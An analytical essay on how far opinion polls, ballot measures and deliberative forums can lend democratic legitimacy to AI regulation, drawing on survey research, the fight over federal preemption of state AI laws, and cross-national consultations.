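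Surveys are most useful for showing what people want. The political scientist Sidney Verba argued that they give every citizen an equal chance of taking part and an equal voice, as Althaus recounts in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*. Elections don't achieve this. Bill Clinton won the American presidency in 1992 with 43% of the vote on a turnout of 55%, so about three-quarters of adults had not voted for him. But unlike an election, a poll binds nobody, and Althaus notes that democratic theory gives no clear standing to preferences people express outside an election. Verba's argument also assumes a random sample, and much of the cross-national evidence on AI comes from opt-in panels.

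Surveys can show whether people feel ignored in the policymaking process. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most American voters thought Washington took AI risks too lightly. But whether a process is fair depends on things few respondents can observe, such as who met the drafters and which objections the drafters answered.

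People can report what has happened to them, such as losing a job, and vote accordingly. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro 1988) describes a theory of democracy built on this, in which politicians who want to stay in office choose policies that voters will be happy with by election day. The theory suits harms that happen often, but it gives voters little control over a rare catastrophe, because a reckless government that has been lucky looks the same on election day as a careful one. Surveys therefore can't show whether a policy on the gravest risks of advanced AI is working.

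### The argument for a mandate

Althaus quotes the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro, who hold that policymakers should generally follow the preferences people express in surveys. Advocates of AI rules can cite many such preferences. In all seven countries of the conjoint experiment, respondents on average agreed that AI requires regulation. In the United States, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test for developers. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes similar majorities in those two states days before the midterm elections.

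Congress had meanwhile done very little. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported in September that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on AI's electricity costs. Advocates conclude that if most citizens want rules and their representatives produce none, the lax policy lacks the public's consent.

The polls show general support for regulating AI, at least in the United States and Europe. They are a weaker guide to particular laws, because people can mean very different things by "regulation". The democratic argument for regulation is also weaker in India and China, where people in the conjoint experiment were almost evenly split between safety and innovation. People who don't get a rule they favour have not necessarily withdrawn their consent, since voters accept many decisions they would have made differently.

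### Opinions that people may not hold

The political scientist Philip Converse raised a more basic objection in the 1960s. He studied interviews in which researchers put the same policy questions to the same Americans about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 were on the same side both times, and 10 in 20 would have been if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse concluded that on at least some issues the public consists of a group with firm opinions and a larger group that answers more or less at random. If a share *s* have firm opinions and the rest toss a coin, half of the coin-tossers will land on the same side twice, so

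*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 13/20,

which gives *s* = 30%. These were issues that politicians had fought over for years. Opinions about AI rules, a newer and more technical subject, could well be less firm.

The standard reply, which Althaus attributes to Page and Shapiro among others, is that random answers largely cancel out in the total. Suppose that 30% of people have firm opinions and favour testing AI models before release by 80 to 20, while the other 70% toss a coin. A poll would find

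0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 50% = 59%

in favour. That is far below 80%, but it puts the majority on the right side.

Page and Shapiro also studied 1,128 policy questions that were asked more than once in American polls between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of them, opinion never moved by as much as 6 points, roughly the change needed to rule out sampling error. Opinion swung back and forth on only 31 of the 173 questions that pollsters had repeated often. When opinion changed, the cause was usually a war, a recession, a gradual social change or news that gave people a reason to think differently.

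American opinion about AI has looked fairly stable so far, with one jump in concern around the arrival of ChatGPT and little movement since. But stability doesn't prove that a poll has the majority right. Suppose 30% of people have firm opinions and oppose a measure by 60 to 40, while a leading question draws 65% of the others into agreeing. The poll would find about 58% in favour, and would find the same next year, because only random errors cancel out and a habit of agreeing with statements pushes answers in one direction.

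Althaus raises the separate problem that political knowledge is unevenly spread. If people who answer at random add equally to both sides, only people with firm opinions decide which side leads, and those people may be richer and better educated than the rest. This matters for AI because better educated people in the conjoint experiment were keener on regulation, while the best-off group cared less than others about putting safety first. Page and Shapiro add that the public often gets biased or misleading information. They found that statements by experts and commentators in the media were associated with large shifts in opinion, so people could respond sensibly to what they heard and still be misled.

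### Costs and priorities

Few polls mention the downsides of the rules they ask about, so their results give a government little authority to impose those downsides. The polls give little authority for a lax policy either, because hardly any pollster has asked people whether they would accept a given risk of disaster in return for faster progress.

Politicians can easily ignore polls on AI because the issue has low salience for voters. Alex Bores, who lost a race for Congress in New York after becoming a top target of the AI industry, commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters for an organisation he launched in September 2026. Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development* that Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. Half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last of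 13 issues that they said they cared about.

A member of Congress could reasonably infer from this poll that doing nothing about AI would lose them few votes. That would explain the inaction but not justify it, because the public's wishes still matter on an issue it ranks thirteenth, and representatives deal with such issues all the time. The low ranking does make it more likely that some answers don't reflect real opinions, since people probably think least about the issues they rank lowest.

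*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, reports surveys in several states and nationwide in which people said they were willing to vote against a candidate because of the candidate's position on AI. They may not do so in a real election, though, where they would also weigh candidates' positions on issues such as prices and immigration.

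Ballot questions are a better test of democratic legitimacy than surveys. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026) notes that some Americans had AI questions on their ballots in November 2026. Voters in a referendum usually hear both sides before they decide and know that the result may take effect, although people who don't vote have no say.

### Polls in the fight over state AI laws

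Campaigners have used this evidence in the dispute over federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have blocked state regulation of AI for ten years. A later version let states regulate if they gave up certain federal funds. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reports a YouGov poll of 763 people who had voted in 2024, in which 55% opposed the provision, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure.

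Opponents of the provision quickly cited the result. Tech Oversight (2025), a campaign group, listed the poll under the heading "The public hates it" and noted that Trump voters opposed the provision by more than 20 points. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* instead quoted the same institute's warning that the provision would override state laws against AI-generated pornography. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. A poll with 55% on one side can hardly explain such a lopsided vote, and other critics, including the conservative Heritage Foundation, had objected that the provision would stop states from protecting their citizens.

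The institute itself wrote that Americans had been unaware of the provision when the House passed it, so many respondents were probably reacting to a description they had just read. The three-to-one ratio also leaves out the 27% who were unsure. Opposition among all respondents was only a little above half, and the margin of error would be about 3.5 points even for a random sample of that size.

In November 2025 Republican leaders considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill, and the Institute for Family Studies polled voters again. *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1* reports that 57% opposed the idea and 19% favoured it. The question asked about adding a provision to "a military spending bill" that would "block states" from regulating AI. Some people may have objected to putting an unrelated measure in a defence bill, whatever they thought of state laws. The institute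 could have tested this by asking a random half of the sample about replacing 50 different state standards with a single national one.

The two results are almost identical. Page and Shapiro would expect that stability from a real collective opinion, but two questions that lean the same way would also produce it. The political effect was modest in any case, since House leaders and the White House revived the idea within months of losing 99 to 1. The White House was preparing an order to have federal agencies challenge state AI laws.

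### Leaving the judgement to experts

Another view is that opinion polls are the wrong tool for judging technical risk. Schmidt describes scholars, such as Giandomenico Majone, who think much of the European Union's legitimacy comes from how well it is served by bodies that don't answer to voters, including its central bank, competition authority and court. On this view, an expert AI regulator would earn its legitimacy by preventing disasters, even if the public would have preferred different rules.

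The Condorcet jury theorem, which Althaus discusses, gives a reason for caution about majorities. It concerns a group voting on a question with a right answer. If 1,001 people judge independently and each has a 52% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If each has a 48% chance, the majority will be right only about 10% of the time. When people's intuitions make them more likely to be wrong than right, asking more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong. People who follow the same news also don't judge independently, so a large sample is less informative than its size suggests.

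Deferring to AI experts rather than the public would probably lead to less alarm about AI, but not necessarily to fewer rules. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which American voters and AI experts both favoured regulation, though voters thought risks to society as a whole were more likely and more serious. Many AI experts also earn their living from the technology, which is a reason to check their judgement against other people's.

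Deciding how much risk to accept also depends partly on values. Suppose experts estimate that a rule would cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1% and delay useful medicines by a year. Experts may be better than the public at estimating these numbers, but that gives them no special authority to decide whether the trade-off is worth making. Schmidt also stresses that the three sources of legitimacy affect one another. If an expert regulator published its estimates and answered its critics, its process would be more legitimate, and people might then accept results they didn't like.

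### Whose wishes count when the effects cross borders

Majority support among Americans could make an American AI law legitimate for Americans. But a few countries develop the most advanced AI, and an accident or a wave of job losses could affect people who cannot vote in those countries.

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in Roman law and, in its modern form, to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, attributes its appeal to people's ordinary wish to have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. The rival all-subjected principle gives a say only to people who live under a government's authority, so someone in Kenya would have no claim to influence American rules.

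Dahl himself saw troubling implications, and mentioned a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections. Robert Goodin goes further and argues that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them. He doesn't expect people who already have the vote to welcome this. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* he recalls that the British middle class, after gaining the vote in 1832, lost interest in extending it to others. Fung and Gray describe more modest versions, such as requiring governments to review how their decisions affect outsiders. Surveys in many countries could contribute to these reviews.

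People who accept the all-affected principle still disagree about how much each person's opinion should count. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, examine whether votes should be weighted by how much a decision affects each voter. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, objects that rights based on interests need not be equal. With AI, how much the weighting matters depends on the harm. Human extinction would affect everyone, so proportional weights would be roughly equal. Job losses might hit countries with many office workers harder, so proportional weighting would give those countries a larger say. Lost benefits count too, because a rule that delays a medical chatbot may matter more in a village without a doctor than in London.

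Counting every adult equally would change the results of the conjoint experiment. The first column below weights the seven countries equally, and the second weights them by rough adult population, such as 1.1 billion for China, 1 billion for India and 265 million for the United States.

| Preference | Each country counts equally | Each adult counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Safety over innovation | 61% | 54% |
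| Government over technology firms | 53% | 54% |
| International over national rules | 53% | 51% |

Safety still leads, but by about 9 points instead of 22. The lead for international rules almost disappears, because Chinese respondents prefer national ones. Someone who wants a global public to have more influence over AI would thus find that this public, at least in these seven countries, only narrowly favours global rules. The second column is rough, however, because nearly four-fifths of these adults live in China and India. The Indian estimates are imprecise, and some Chinese respondents may not have answered freely. None of the world's poorest countries took part.

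International institutions give seats to governments rather than people. Delegations from 163 countries attended the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) contrasts this with the G7 summit in Évian, where leaders of rich countries met AI executives in the same six weeks. The Geneva meeting gave a voice to states that don't develop advanced AI, but it gave their citizens one only as far as their governments represent them. In some countries, a good survey might be the closest substitute for that representation.

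### What people think after they have deliberated

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, tries to address non-attitudes. Researchers survey a sample, give its members balanced information, have them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. They want to find out what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly. *DeliberationBench* (2026) cites research in which average opinion often shifted substantially, participants learned about the subject, and political opponents sometimes moved closer together. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people also learn about and discuss an issue, but they end by making joint recommendations, whereas a deliberative poll records what each person privately thinks.

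Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held a deliberative poll on AI chatbots in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Each country's participants met separately online over a weekend and discussed 38 proposals, such as whether chatbots should tell users that they are not human. Software managed the queue of speakers and prompted people who had said nothing. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same surveys before and after the discussions but did not take part in them.

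| Share who thought AI has a positive impact | Change in points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | +8.8 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | +4.6 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| Germany | +4.6 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Brazil | +4.1 | 77.6% | 81.7% |

Participants became more positive in all four countries. They also heard about drawbacks, since agreement that chatbots copy the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. The figures in the table are for participants only and don't subtract any change in the control group. The share of participants who had used a chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 points between the two surveys, and trying one may have improved some people's opinion as much as the discussions did.

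The gap between countries hardly changed. Brazilians were 28 points more positive than Americans before the weekend and 27 points afterwards. If Americans were gloomier only because they had thought less or knew less about AI, discussion should have narrowed the gap. Deliberation doesn't remove every obstacle to comparing countries, though, because people who tend to agree with survey statements will probably still do so after discussion.

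Chang and colleagues' claim that the participants were highly representative of their countries is doubtful. YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. Of the 3,974 it invited, 39% turned up. About 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, whereas Google's later polling put chatbot use at 40% of Americans. The questions may have differed, but people who volunteer to spend a weekend discussing chatbots probably like them more than most people do, and weighting for age, sex and education can't fully correct for that.

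*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises two objections to deliberative polls in general. Such polls show what a better-informed public would want rather than what the actual public wants, and participants can choose only among options the organisers have set. The Meta forum is a clear case of the second problem. Meta chose the countries, and the proposals were about how chatbots should behave. Nobody asked participants whether companies should build much more powerful systems, or who should be able to stop them.

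*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, an account of the forum from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, bases the method on the claims of people affected by a policy. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the forum as a new way of governing technology and mentions an earlier forum on bullying in virtual worlds, which had over 6,000 participants from 32 countries. By Schmidt's criteria, such forums do well on consultation but badly on accountability, unless a company has to explain what it did with the advice.

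The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, consults people in far more countries. Its Global Dialogues reached over 6,000 people in 70 countries in seven rounds during 2025, using an AI-based system that asks people for their reasons as well as their answers. According to CIP's *How the World Lives with AI*, 53% of participants expected AI to improve their community's well-being and 23% expected it to make things worse. On the availability of good jobs, 28% expected an improvement and 55% a decline. These are answers at one point in time, so they can't show whether deliberation changed anyone's mind.

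CIP also found that 58% of participants trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf. If that is right, many people doubt the representatives who would have to turn their wishes into AI laws. But people willing to take part through an AI-based system are likely to be unusually comfortable with AI. The seven rounds also had only 6,000 participants in total, or about 860 per round and 12 per country in each round, which is far too few to tell whether Brazilians and Americans differ on this as well.
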